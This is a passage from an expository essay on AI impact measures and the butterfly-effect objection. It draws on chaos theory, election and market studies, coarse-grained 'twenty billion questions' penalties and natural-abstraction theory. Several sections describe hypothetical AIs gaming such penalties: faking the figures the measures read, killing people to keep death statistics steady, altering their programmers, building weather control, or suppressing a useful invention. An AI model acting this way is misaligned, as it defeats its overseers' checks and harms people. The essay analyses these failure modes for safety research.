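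Weather is the state of the air on a given day, and climate is the distribution from which those states are drawn. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on 14 March ten years from now, but the usual number of rainy days there in March is well known. Park gives the example of the Mojave Desert, where changing some detail of the distant past would redraw the weather on every later day from the same distribution, so most days would still be sunny. Some slow variations also remain predictable for longer than daily weather. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only these slow variations, and its forecasts for weeks five and six beat those of the leading European physics-based system on several measures.

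Because small disturbances leave the frequencies unchanged, a designer could penalise an agent for changing predicted probabilities instead of actual states, though this has its own difficulties.

### When the frequencies change too

When a chaotic system has more than one attractor, its starting state can make a permanent difference. Campbell reports Shen's point that chaotic and regular behaviour can coexist in one system. Both occur in Lorenz's equations when ρ is 24.4. Depending on where it starts, the fluid either settles into steady circulation or keeps changing direction irregularly forever. Near the boundary between the two sets of starting states, a tiny push can determine which long-run distribution the system reaches.

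The same equations also have a tipping point. If the circulation is steady at ρ = 24.4 and the heating slowly increases, the steady state becomes unstable at about 24.7 and the motion turns chaotic. Lowering the heating back to 24.4 does not restore the steady circulation, because the chaotic attractor exists there too and the system is now on it. The motion stays chaotic until ρ falls to about 24.1. A small, temporary change in the heating therefore produces a lasting change in the statistics.

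A forcing, an outside influence that alters the conditions themselves, changes the distribution more directly. Added greenhouse gas, for example, shifts the averages and the frequency of extremes, but like a flap, it doesn't determine the weather on a particular day ten years from now. Likewise, the data-centre AI would rearrange air molecules through normal cooling or by causing an ice age, but only the ice age would change what kind of weather people should expect.

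Some small causes have large effects without any chaos. *Does butterfly affect?*, a post on an internet forum, gives the example of a pot of supercooled water, which is below freezing point but still liquid. One speck of dust can make the whole pot freeze. A commenter objected that this is not chaos, because the water moves from a precarious state to a stable one and stays there. If the room is dusty, another speck would have frozen the water a moment later. In a very clean room, the first speck might make a lasting difference.

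### Did the flap cause the storm?

Philosophers disagree about whether a flap causes any storms if it changes which storms occur but not how likely storms are. Park's paper illustrates the problem with a butterfly that flapped its wings long ago and a tornado that touched down today in a particular part of Texas. If the usual chance of a tornado there on any given day is 1 in 10,000, mixing makes today's chance 1 in 10,000 whether or not the butterfly flapped, even with everything else about the starting state held fixed. Lorenz similarly pointed out in 1972 that a flap that can produce a tornado can equally well prevent one.

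But the tornado did happen. If the butterfly had not flapped, the weather would have developed differently, with a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of no tornado. So in the ordinary sense, there would have been no tornado without the flap. A sunny day in the Mojave doesn't depend on the flap in this way, because it would probably have been sunny anyway. The events that do are mainly rare ones.

The flap does not cause the tornado according to theories that define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect, but it does according to theories based on what would have happened without it, including a slightly relaxed version of David Lewis's 1973 account. Under the second kind of theory, countless other events around the same time, including every other flap, also cause the tornado. Park concludes that the ordinary meaning of "cause" is not definite enough to settle whether the flap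 causes the tornado.

Park argues against the first kind of theory, which says that the flap does nothing, by comparing the flap with a man's sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down. Neither changes the tornado's probability. The sneeze doesn't because no way of sneezing could affect the tornado in time. The wings, however, can move in a great many slightly different ways, some of which lead to the tornado and most of which do not, and these are so finely mixed that the tornado is equally likely whether or not the butterfly flaps. Equal probabilities can thus mean either that an act has no influence on an event or that its influence is too intricate to show up as a correlation.

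The forum post also argues against treating the flap as a cause, but on the grounds that the real world is full of random disturbances and the effect of one flap does not stand out from them. A commenter replied that, on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, the right test is to remove the flap and hold all the other disturbances fixed, and that the weather does then change. The commenter thought the mistake was to single out one disturbance as the cause when any number of others have an equal claim.

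Another commenter pointed out that the "noise" depends partly on what the observer doesn't know. A good enough predictor that tracked every other wingbeat on Earth might find that one flap noticeably changed the chance of a tornado. Park agrees that the probabilities are equal only for broad descriptions such as "the butterfly flaps". Given the exact motion of the wings and state of everything else, the tornado is either certain or impossible. To exploit this, someone would have to know which exact motions lead to a tornado and be able to carry one out, which Park thinks would take godlike powers of prediction and control.

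## Do small disturbances change elections, markets and history?

A designer could leave air molecules out of an impact measure with little loss, but it would be harder to leave out who becomes president or whether a war starts. So it matters whether divergence that starts in the atmosphere spreads to human affairs. It could spread in at least three ways: weather changes what people do on a given day, small shifts in timing change which child a couple conceives, and a small disturbance can change the winner of a nearly tied contest.

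Nobody has traced a disturbance from a wingbeat or a warm computer to an election result, because doing so would require a second copy of the world for comparison. Researchers have instead studied separate links in the chain, mostly using events far larger than a wingbeat.

### Different children

A very small disturbance can change which child is conceived. A man typically releases well over a hundred million sperm at once, and each carries a different half of his genes. Shuffling whole chromosomes alone allows 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million, and the chromosomes in each pair also exchange segments. Which sperm reaches the egg depends on tiny movements in a fluid, so a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different sperm.

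After such a short delay, the egg would be the same. The child who is born and the child who would have been born therefore get the same genes from the mother and share, on average, half of the genes they get from the father. That makes them more alike than ordinary siblings, but the sperm determines the sex, so about half the time a boy would replace a girl or the reverse. After a month's delay the egg would be different too, and the two possible children would be only as alike as ordinary siblings.

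Even a passing shower can cause such a delay, if someone waits for it to stop and gets home ten minutes later. Once the weather over a region differs from what it would have been, the timing of most people's days there changes by at least a few seconds, and nearly every child conceived from then on is a different person from the one who would have been conceived otherwise. No experiment has shown this. It is an inference from the biology of conception and simulations of the atmosphere, but it is hard to escape because a change of seconds is enough.

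Disturbances that change which children are conceived affect public life slowly. Everyone who will vote in the next eighteen years is already alive, and heads of government are mostly middle-aged or older, so a disturbance today would take half a century or more to replace most of them in this way. After that, it could replace anyone. Adolf Hitler was conceived in the summer of 1888, and a slight change to his parents' evening would have given them a different child.

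In a country with a million births a year, redrawing every conception would change nearly every name in the birth register but barely change the proportion of boys. Chance alone typically moves the number of boys by about 500 (half the square root of a million), or 0.05% of births.

### Near-ties and the weather

George W. Bush won the US presidency in 2000 because he won Florida by 537 votes, 2,912,790 to Al Gore's 2,912,253. If 269 of Bush's Florida voters had chosen Gore instead, Gore would have become president.

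*The Butterfly Did It*, by Wand, Shotts and colleagues, examines one thing that may have tipped the result, the "butterfly" ballot used in Palm Beach County. The ballot listed the presidential candidates in two columns, with a single column of punch holes between them. Gore was second in the left column, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, who was first in the right column. The official in charge had reportedly spread the names over two pages to make the type larger.

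Buchanan received 3,407 votes in Palm Beach County in the first count. Wand and colleagues predicted his vote in 3,053 US counties from earlier elections and demographic data, and Palm Beach had the most anomalous excess. Absentee voters in the county used an ordinary ballot, and his share among them was only a quarter of his election-day share, which is evidence against unexpectedly strong local support. No other Florida county had a significant gap between his absentee and election-day shares. His election-day votes in Palm Beach also tended to come from people who had voted for the Democrat in the Senate race. The researchers concluded that the ballot's layout led at least 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Buchanan by mistake, nearly four times Bush's margin in Florida.

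This is strong evidence that a minor decision changed who became president, but a decision about a whole county's ballot is a far larger disturbance than a wingbeat. The margin was also so small that many other things could each have tipped the result. Imai and King, in *Did Illegal Overseas Absentee Ballots Decide the 2000 U.S. Presidential Election?*, point out that Gore led by 202 votes among those cast on election day, and that Bush overtook him only when absentee ballots from overseas were counted.

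Even so, Florida in 2000 was not close enough for just any accident to change the result. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether each of about 58,000 people, 1% of the two candidates' voters, went out to vote. The effects would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the margin by only about 120 votes. The ballot mattered because it pushed thousands of people in the same direction, even though Gore lost only about 0.07% of his state total to it.

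Rain can also influence many voters in the same direction, and a small disturbance can change whether it rains. An act in early October 2000 had time to affect whether it rained on 7 November. *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain* (Gomez, Hansford and Krause, 2007) used data from over 22,000 weather stations to estimate the rainfall and snowfall in every US county on the day of 14 presidential elections. It found that an inch more rain than normal lowered turnout by just under 1%, that an inch of snow lowered it by almost half a percent, and that bad weather helped the Republicans. According to *George Bush and the Rain God*, a summary of the study in The Wilson Quarterly, the Republican candidate gained 2.5 percentage points of the vote for each extra inch of rain.

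Those two figures don't fit together if rain only keeps people at home. If 55% of adults vote, split evenly, and one adult in a hundred then stays away, the Republican share rises by at most about 0.9 points, and only if every absentee is a Democrat. Horiuchi and Kang (2018), in *Why the Republican Party should pray for rain this November*, argue that rain also led at least 1% of voting-age adults to switch from the Democrat to the Republican on wet election days. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, twice as much as when a voter stays home.

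The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers. A storm soaks hundreds of neighbouring counties at once, so three thousand counties provide far fewer than three thousand independent tests. *Randomization Inference with Rainfall Data* (Cooperman, 2017) repeated the turnout analysis using 73 years of real weather patterns to see how large an apparent effect could arise by chance. It found the estimate varies more from sample to sample than the usual standard errors had implied. Horiuchi and Kang worked from the same election data, so their result is probably less certain too.

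Econlib (2011) quotes passages in which Gomez and colleagues take the original estimates at face value and recalculate each election under two weather extremes. In one, no rain or snow fell anywhere. In the other, every county had its worst weather from any of the 14 election days. A dry day in 2000 would have given Gore Florida and the presidency. The worst weather in 1960 would have given Richard Nixon 106 more electoral votes, 55 more than he needed to beat John F. Kennedy. The researchers counted no other changes of president, but a reader, David R. Henderson, noticed that the 43 extra electoral votes they gave Gerald Ford in 1976 would have elected him too. Henderson seems to be right, since Jimmy Carter won by 297 to 240.

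Two or three of the 14 elections could have gone the other way, but only in weather more extreme than the whole country would have on any single day. In the rest, the margins were too large for rain to change the winner. A disturbance a few weeks before polling day can change the winner of a close election, but probably not of a landslide.

Share prices also seem to respond slightly to the weather. In *Good Day Sunshine*, Hirshleifer and Shumway (2001) compared daily returns at 26 stock exchanges from 1982 to 1997 with how cloudy each city was relative to the norm for the time of year. They proposed that sunshine puts traders in a good mood, which the traders mistake for good economic prospects. In New York, the market rose at an annual rate of 24.8% on perfectly sunny days and 8.7% on fully overcast ones. Across all the exchanges, daily returns were about 0.09 percentage points higher on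 clear days than on overcast ones, a difference roughly equal to the average daily return.

But cloud cover explained only 0.02% of the variation in daily returns, because ordinary news moves prices much more. The study shows an average effect of weather on a market, across some 90,000 daily observations. It doesn't show that the effect grows afterwards, as an error in a weather forecast does, or even that it lasts until the next morning.

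### Accidents that last

A changed result matters more if its effects persist. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken looked for lasting effects in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They reasoned that once an attacker has fired or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading, because those countries differ in many other ways.

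In a study of 298 assassination attempts on leaders, 59 killed their target. After the death of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than after an autocrat's narrow escape. The deaths of democratic leaders made no comparable difference. So the path of a bullet can change a country's institutions for years, at least where much depends on one person. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study includes only 59 deaths.

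One of the escapes involved the weather directly. In November 1939 Hitler gave his annual speech in a Munich beer hall, where a carpenter named Georg Elser had hidden a bomb in a pillar behind the platform. Fog was expected to stop Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he finished early to catch a train, and the bomb exploded 13 minutes after he left.

Probability theory has a simple model of how a chance event can have lasting effects. An urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas the proportion of heads in repeated tosses of a fair coin always settles at one half. Drawing red first raises the expected final proportion of red from one half to two thirds, and drawing blue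 first lowers it to one third. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the next draw moves the expected final proportion by only about half a percentage point. Early draws therefore affect the result much more than late ones. Social scientists call this dependence on early events *path dependence*.

People who copy each other behave a little like the urn. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment approximated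 running the same history eight times.

A song's share of the downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group who chose independently. In a second experiment, the researchers made the earlier choices more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of popularity, and the differences between worlds grew. Quality still had some effect. The songs that did best among independent listeners never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

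In both experiments, the gap between hits and flops was wider in all eight worlds than among independent listeners. Someone who knew the setup could have predicted that copying would make the market more unequal, but not which song would come top.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, tested how persistent such accidents are. The researchers inverted the popularity ranking and showed newcomers the false figures. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than on their website, because real markets also have advertising and critics.

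It is harder to establish whether real markets lock in accidents for decades, because nobody can rerun their history to check. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had already learned it, not because it was the best layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was poor.

### The case for structure

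Many historians and social scientists think that accidents like these change little of importance. Fernand Braudel, the French historian of the Mediterranean, treated battles and the acts of princes as foam on the surface of much slower changes in geography, trade and population. On this view, an accident could change which king signs a treaty without preventing a rise in the price of grain.

Invention offers some of the best evidence that small disturbances don't always change history. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had never been born, Americans would probably have had telephones at about the same time, under another company's name. However,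 the list cannot show how many ideas occurred to just one person, or to nobody.

Cities can recover even from enormous shocks. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) found that the typical Japanese city bombed by the Allies regained its former size rank within about 15 years of the war. Harbours, flat land and road connections presumably drew people back. The relative sizes of cities therefore behave more like the temperature of a room with a thermostat than like the urn. If destruction on that scale leaves so little trace in them, a small disturbance such as a shower of rain is unlikely to leave more.

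E. H. Carr, in *What Is History?* (1961), gave a different reason for setting accidents aside. In his example, a man called Robinson is crossing the road at a blind corner to buy cigarettes when he is killed by a driver who has been drinking and whose car has faulty brakes. Robinson would have lived if he had not been a smoker. Carr still thought historians should explain the death by the drinking, the brakes and the corner, because those causes also explain other accidents and knowing them helps prevent more, whereas Robinson's smoking explains only this death.

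That advice is sensible for historians, but it doesn't help an impact measure that compares actual outcomes. Carr accepted that Robinson would otherwise have lived, and a measure that counts who is alive would register the difference even if historians learned nothing from it. Braudel and the students of invention make a stronger claim, that the large outcomes would have been much the same. Hindsight makes this claim easy to overrate. Salganik and colleagues observe that people who copy each other end up agreeing more, so a hit looks inevitable even though a different song won in another group of listeners.

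The dispute is most active over institutions and moral beliefs. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was due in large part to a particular campaign and was not the inevitable result of economic change. Other scholars attribute it much more to economic forces. Neither side can settle the matter by experiment, as Salganik and colleagues could with songs, because there was only one abolition to study.

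### Fragile and robust variables

Much of the disagreement disappears when the two sides say which variables they mean. The variables most sensitive to a small disturbance are the names of people born after it, the dates of particular events and the winners of close contests. Each depends on a single chance outcome, which nothing averages out or reverses. Physics and biology make it likely that almost any act eventually changes these variables, although nobody has observed this.

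Rates, totals and long trends are much more robust. Some, such as the proportion of boys, combine many separate accidents that mostly cancel out. Others, such as the relative sizes of Japanese cities, have something that restores them after a shock. Chaos in the atmosphere similarly rearranges storms without changing the climate, but the evidence for societies is weaker. Physicists can run a model of the atmosphere many times and check that its statistics hold, while historians have only one history to study, and its conditions keep changing.

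Some variables fall in between because an early accident can permanently affect them, such as a technical standard, a constitution or perhaps a moral norm. Even a total can become fragile if one decision can change it. A country's population hardly depends on who is president in ordinary times, but it would depend heavily on who is president in a crisis where one candidate would launch nuclear weapons and the other would not.

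## Can a coarser description of the world repair the measure?

Almost any act eventually changes the positions of air molecules, but few acts change the climate. A designer could therefore leave the molecules out of the impact measure and compare averages and totals instead. This is coarse-graining, which treats world states as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a version called "twenty billion questions".

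### Twenty billion questions

The designer first chooses a huge number of varied facts about the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong's 2012 post had listed others, such as the volume of sewage pumped through every city and ticket prices for travelling circuses. For continuous quantities like pressure, the designer picks ranges and records only which range the value falls in.

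Every possible world w then has a list of values, V_w. Worlds with the same list form a cell and count as the same world. The AI estimates the probability of each cell if it is switched on and if it is not, and the largest gap is the penalty:

R = max |P(V_w | AI on) − P(V_w | AI off)|, taken over all worlds w

The comparison would be meaningless without the cells, because an exact world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases. A cell can contain worlds of both kinds, as long as no variable directly shows whether the AI is on. The designer must therefore leave out the AI's own electricity use, but could include the whole county's if the AI's share is too small to notice.

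The variables don't have to be things people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of them so that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some. Taking over an economy while keeping ten numbers steady might be easy, but doing it with billions should be far harder because the plan has to satisfy every constraint at once. Nobody has to measure the variables precisely or even define them well. The Shanghai closing numbers, for example, could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the AI could still use it to sort worlds into cells.

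### Averages and the ice age

The AI that cools a data centre shows what coarse-graining can achieve. Suppose the yearly mean temperature of a region varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7°C. Two histories with the same climate but different weather will then typically differ by about 1°C in any one year. If the years are independent, their 30-year means will differ by only about 0.2°C. Let an ice age lower the temperature by 5°C. (All these figures are invented.)

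| What the measure compares | Normal cooling | Ice age | Weights μ at which the AI cools normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of air molecules | 100 (the maximum) | 100 | none |
| Mean temperature of one year | about 1 | about 5 | 0.5 to 8 |
| Mean temperature of 30 years | about 0.2 | about 5 | about 0.4 to 40 |

The last column uses the same task scores as before, 8 for normal cooling and 10 for the ice age. Averaging over one year already gives the designer a usable range of weights, and averaging over thirty years widens it.

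Coarse-graining alone does not repair the measure. The air pressure in Dhaka at noon next Tuesday is a single number, but it is as sensitive to small disturbances as any storm. Closing prices on a particular day may be nearly as sensitive. If the measure compares what actually happens in the two worlds, such variables will differ after almost any act. The designer has to average them over long periods or, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, compare their probabilities instead of their values.

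### Too many cells

The formula also has a problem unrelated to chaos. Suppose the designer uses a billion yes-or-no variables, and with the AI off each has an independent 50% chance of being "yes". There are so many cells that each has a probability of practically zero. Now suppose the AI raises the chance of "yes" to 90% for every variable, which is an enormous change. The most likely cell is the one with a billion yeses, but its probability is 0.9 multiplied by itself a billion times, which is still practically zero. R, the largest change in any cell's probability, is therefore practically zero too. The formula gives a large penalty only if the AI makes one particular combination of values much more or less likely, and with this many variables most catastrophes would not do that.

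Armstrong and Levinstein offer their formula only as an example and write that softer versions could also work. One candidate adds up the gaps over all cells and halves the total, giving a number between 0 and 1. But this version reacts too strongly to small changes. If the AI moves each variable from 50% to 50.1%, the expected number of yeses rises by a million, while chance typically moves the actual number by about 16,000. The two cases are then easy to tell apart, so the penalty is close to its maximum.

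A designer could also compare the variables one at a time and use the largest gap found for any of them.

| Version of the penalty | Every variable moves from 50% to 50.1% | Every variable moves from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap for any cell | about 0 | about 0 |
| Half the sum of gaps over all cells | about 1 | about 1 |
| Largest gap for any single variable | 0.001 | 0.4 |

Only the last version distinguishes the trivial change from the enormous one. It also fits Armstrong and Levinstein's picture of their proposal as a box with many dimensions inside which the AI has to manoeuvre. But it ignores combinations of variables. If floods and hospital power cuts each stayed as common as before but began to happen on the same days, no single variable would show a change.

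### Missing variables and faked ones

A list of this kind might catch an AI that is taking over the world, but it would not protect the vase, because a robot can break the vase without changing air pressure or circus ticket prices. To prevent ordinary side effects, the designer has to add the things people want left alone, and both those additions and the weights depend on human values. Without weights, a penalty set by the largest gap would count a change in ticket prices as much as an equally large change in the death rate.

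Armstrong admitted in 2012 that the cells might group worlds that people find very different, or separate worlds that people consider the same. For example, a world where a small language has died out might share a cell with one where people still speak it. An AI could also harm a chosen person without noticeably changing any total.

Measurements can also be faked. Armstrong thought an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while leaving every country's economic output unchanged, but he found it more plausible that the AI would tamper with whatever method supplied the figures. An AI that controlled the Shanghai wire, for example, could easily keep sending believable prices after the exchange had closed. Armstrong suggested estimating each quantity in many different ways, or building an AI whose beliefs are about the real economy rather than a reading. The second option gives up the convenience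 of loosely defined variables.

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could set all the variables to whatever values it wanted. They hope to catch it before it makes sweeping changes. That works only if every route to such power disturbs some variable along the way. They give plausible reasons to believe this but do not prove it.

### Forcing the world back onto its path

Yudkowsky thought the proposal in Armstrong's 2012 post would produce the kind of AI it was meant to prevent. He replied that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world as close as possible to the coarse path it would have followed without the AI. He argued that giving some variables more weight than others would not help, because an AI with a huge penalty to minimise over the whole world has a reason to control the whole world.

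He later gave examples. An AI that cures cancer might offset the effect by killing other people to keep the yearly death statistics constant. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. It might also build a weather-control system so that its later acts no longer disturb the weather.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a less violent example in episode 15 of AXRP (2022). Someone asks a low-impact AI for a material with very unusual properties, hoping to build new industries around it. The AI makes as little of the material as it can and tries to stop people from doing anything important with it, because new industries would be a large impact.

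Coarse-graining makes offsetting more practical. No AI could put every air molecule back where it would have been, because it could not work out where that was. But the number of deaths expected next year is fairly predictable, so an AI could restore it. Tracking more variables makes offsetting harder, since ten million killings would also change police records, funerals and the average age of the dead. But the cure also changes many of these variables, and each change gives the AI something else to correct.

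How strong the incentive is depends on the version of the penalty:

- If the AI compares what actually happens with a world in which nobody switched it on, the incentive is at its strongest. Its mere presence alters the weather, so it has differences to remove even before it starts on its task.
- If the baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing, it can avoid all penalties by staying idle. It has a reason to offset only when a task is worth doing.
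- If it compares probabilities, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, controlling the weather can itself be costly. Suppose the temperature would have had a 50% chance of falling in its middle range, and the AI makes this certain. For that variable alone, the gap is 0.5. But the AI still has a reason to offset the cancer cure, because the cure lowers the expected number of deaths and the killings raise it again.
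- The stepwise inaction baseline removes that reason once the cure is out in the world, because the saved patients are then part of the baseline. A far-sighted AI might still build the weather-control system. Suppose it has ten tasks, each with a saturated penalty of 100. If building the system during the first task reduces the penalty for each of the other nine to 5, the total falls from 1,000 to 145. Building it adds nothing to the penalty for the first task, which is already at its maximum.

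Armstrong and Levinstein's partial remedy for offsetting is to exempt the intended result from the penalty. In their example, an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold a year later. The penalty compares worlds where the AI gave the advice with worlds where a random selector did, counting only those in which the owners make this announcement. The owners are rich in both, so the AI has no reason to make them poor again. However, the method requires a reasonable chance of success without the AI. A random selector might well pick a winning share, but it would almost never produce a cure for cancer.

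### Can chaos choose the variables?

The designer would not need to list values if facts about the world determined the right variables. Armstrong hinted at this in 2012 with the example of two gases in neighbouring compartments of equal size. If someone is about to remove the partition, the average of the two pressures helps predict what happens next, but the individual pressures soon stop mattering.

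Wentworth has built a theory around this idea. He starts with billiard balls that roll without friction and lose no energy when they collide. Each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction, so after thirty collisions an error has grown about a billionfold, and nobody can predict where the balls will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the size of the table are the same after a thousand collisions as at the start. Because of chaos, these few quantities are the only things known about the balls at the start that remain useful for prediction. For a gas, they correspond to quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume.

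Wentworth expects the same in most systems, across space as well as time. A person across the room can use the position of a water bottle but not the motion of its molecules. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that such summaries exist for most of the physical world, that many kinds of mind will learn to use them, and that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind. He told AXRP that a robust notion of abstraction would give a robust notion of impact, because people care about large objects and not about "rattlings of molecules in the air". A designer could then calculate which variables to penalise instead of choosing them.

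Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put part of this into mathematics. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate parts of the world. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first equation means that once Λ is known, one part gives no further information about the other. The second means that either part is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and because of chaos, the molecules in one chunk give no other information about those in a distant chunk. Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents in processes where part of the state persists while everything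 else gets scrambled, as climate persists while the weather changes.

Their main theorem concerns two agents that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different concepts. If one agent's latent is natural, it can be worked out from any latent the other agent uses to explain how the two parts are connected. This is because the other agent's latent must account for all the information that two chunks of gas share. If each chunk alone reveals the temperature, that latent must reveal it too.

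The theorem also holds approximately. In the worked example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree, and a person who has seen the second result is uncertain about the first by only 0.058 bits on average. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) The theorem then guarantees that a person who knows only the coin's bias is uncertain about the result by at most about 0.12 bits.

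This addresses the worry that an AI will change how it represents the world and leave the impact measure's variables without a meaning. If temperature is a natural latent, an AI with an entirely new physics would still have the information needed to calculate it, as long as its predictions about the gas stayed the same. Finding the calculation inside the AI would be a separate task.

### How good is the evidence?

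Wentworth and Lorell point to several signs that different minds converge on the same concepts. Babies learn words from a few examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word might refer to. Researchers have found human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge parts of separately trained networks.

Other results are less encouraging. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, cites an experiment in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories inside two early language models, ELMo and BERT. ELMo distinguished people, BERT distinguished dates, and both separated large numbers from small ones. The categories partly matched human ones, but according to the study they may vary with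 a model's design, training data and training task. These models are far smaller than current ones, so the results are weak evidence about what an advanced AI would learn.

Jenner and colleagues also find gaps in the theory, including that its definitions depend on how someone divides the world into parts. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the side is redundant information. But the redundancy disappears if a physicist describes the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth replied that physics favours dividing the world into local patches, because things interact directly only with their neighbours.

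The theory also doesn't specify how far away "far away" is. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet from it, but not to anyone in another galaxy. Several of Wentworth's earlier theorems apply only at infinite distance, where almost everything people care about has been lost. The designer of an impact measure therefore still has to choose the scale, and at a large enough scale the description omits the vase as well as the molecules.

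Jenner and colleagues noted that no theorem showed the surviving summaries to be small, and Wentworth conceded that he had claimed too much on this point. Jenner and colleagues also reported that there had been no major empirical tests almost two years after he announced the project. *Natural Latents* strengthens the mathematics, but it contains worked examples rather than experiments and acknowledges that a natural latent does not always exist. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in the field.

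Even a complete theory would not fully answer the butterfly-effect objection, because information can last a long time and still be easy to change at the start. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes a good abstraction as something that can be learned from many places, such as the speed of a gear, which can be learned from any small patch of its metal. The name of the US president also fits this description, since it is recorded in millions of documents and memories. So does a person's genome, since almost every cell contains a copy. A commenter on Wentworth's billiard-ball argument pointed out that noise does not wipe out genes over time, because the body keeps copying them.

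A delay of a few seconds can change which child is conceived, and a very small disturbance can decide a close election. A measure that compared the actual values of all natural abstractions would therefore include many variables that almost any act eventually alters. The designer could keep only variables that small disturbances rarely affect, such as a region's climate or population size, but then the penalty would not depend on which people are alive.

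## Does comparing predictions instead of outcomes repair it?

People on a coast care where the next hurricane strikes, so a designer can't leave hurricanes out of an impact measure as easily as the positions of air molecules. But an AI that cools a data centre doesn't know where its waste heat will eventually send a hurricane, so its estimate of the danger to each town stays the same. A designer could therefore compare what the AI predicts will happen if it acts with what it predicts will happen if it does nothing, and ignore how much the actual outcomes would differ.

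This is the first of the two methods in Armstrong's 2012 post, which subtracts one set of probabilities from the other. The second averages the gap between the two actual worlds over everything the AI is unsure about. Let P₁ and P₀ be the AI's probability distributions over futures with and without the action, and let W₁ and W₀ be the worlds that would actually result:

Difference in predictions = D(P₁, P₀)

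Expected realised difference = E[d(W₁, W₀)]

Here D is a distance between two distributions, d is a distance between two worlds, and E means the average over the AI's uncertainty.

### A hundred places

Suppose one hurricane will come ashore next year at one of 100 places, each with a 1% chance whether or not the AI acts. Let d, the realised difference, be 0 if the hurricane strikes the same place in the world where the AI acts and the world where it doesn't, and 1 otherwise. Because the atmosphere is mixing, knowing where the hurricane strikes in one world doesn't help predict where it strikes in the other, so the AI can treat the two locations as independent draws. They match with probability 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the expected value of d is 0.99. If the AI subtracts the probabilities instead, it gets 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 for every place.

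The next table adds two AIs that control the hurricane. It gives two measures of the difference in predictions: the largest gap at any one place, and half the sum of the gaps over all places (the *total variation distance*).

| What the AI does | Expected realised difference | Largest gap | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warms the air, with no predictable effect | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends the hurricane to one of the 50 western places at random | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
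| Sends the hurricane into one chosen city | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The expected realised difference is the same in every row, because any place the AI picks has a 1% chance of being the place the hurricane would have struck anyway. A penalty based on this difference would not discourage the AI from aiming a hurricane at a city. Total variation has a different value in each of the three cases.

The order of the calculation matters and is easy to get wrong. Naiff and Goel argue that impact should mean predictable impact, but their illustrative formula takes the largest gap between the features of the two worlds before averaging. If the features record whether the hurricane struck each place, the formula gives 0.99 for the AI that only warms the air. It also gives 0.99 for doing nothing if the AI draws the baseline world separately. Averaging each feature before taking the largest gap would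 give 0 in both cases.

### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

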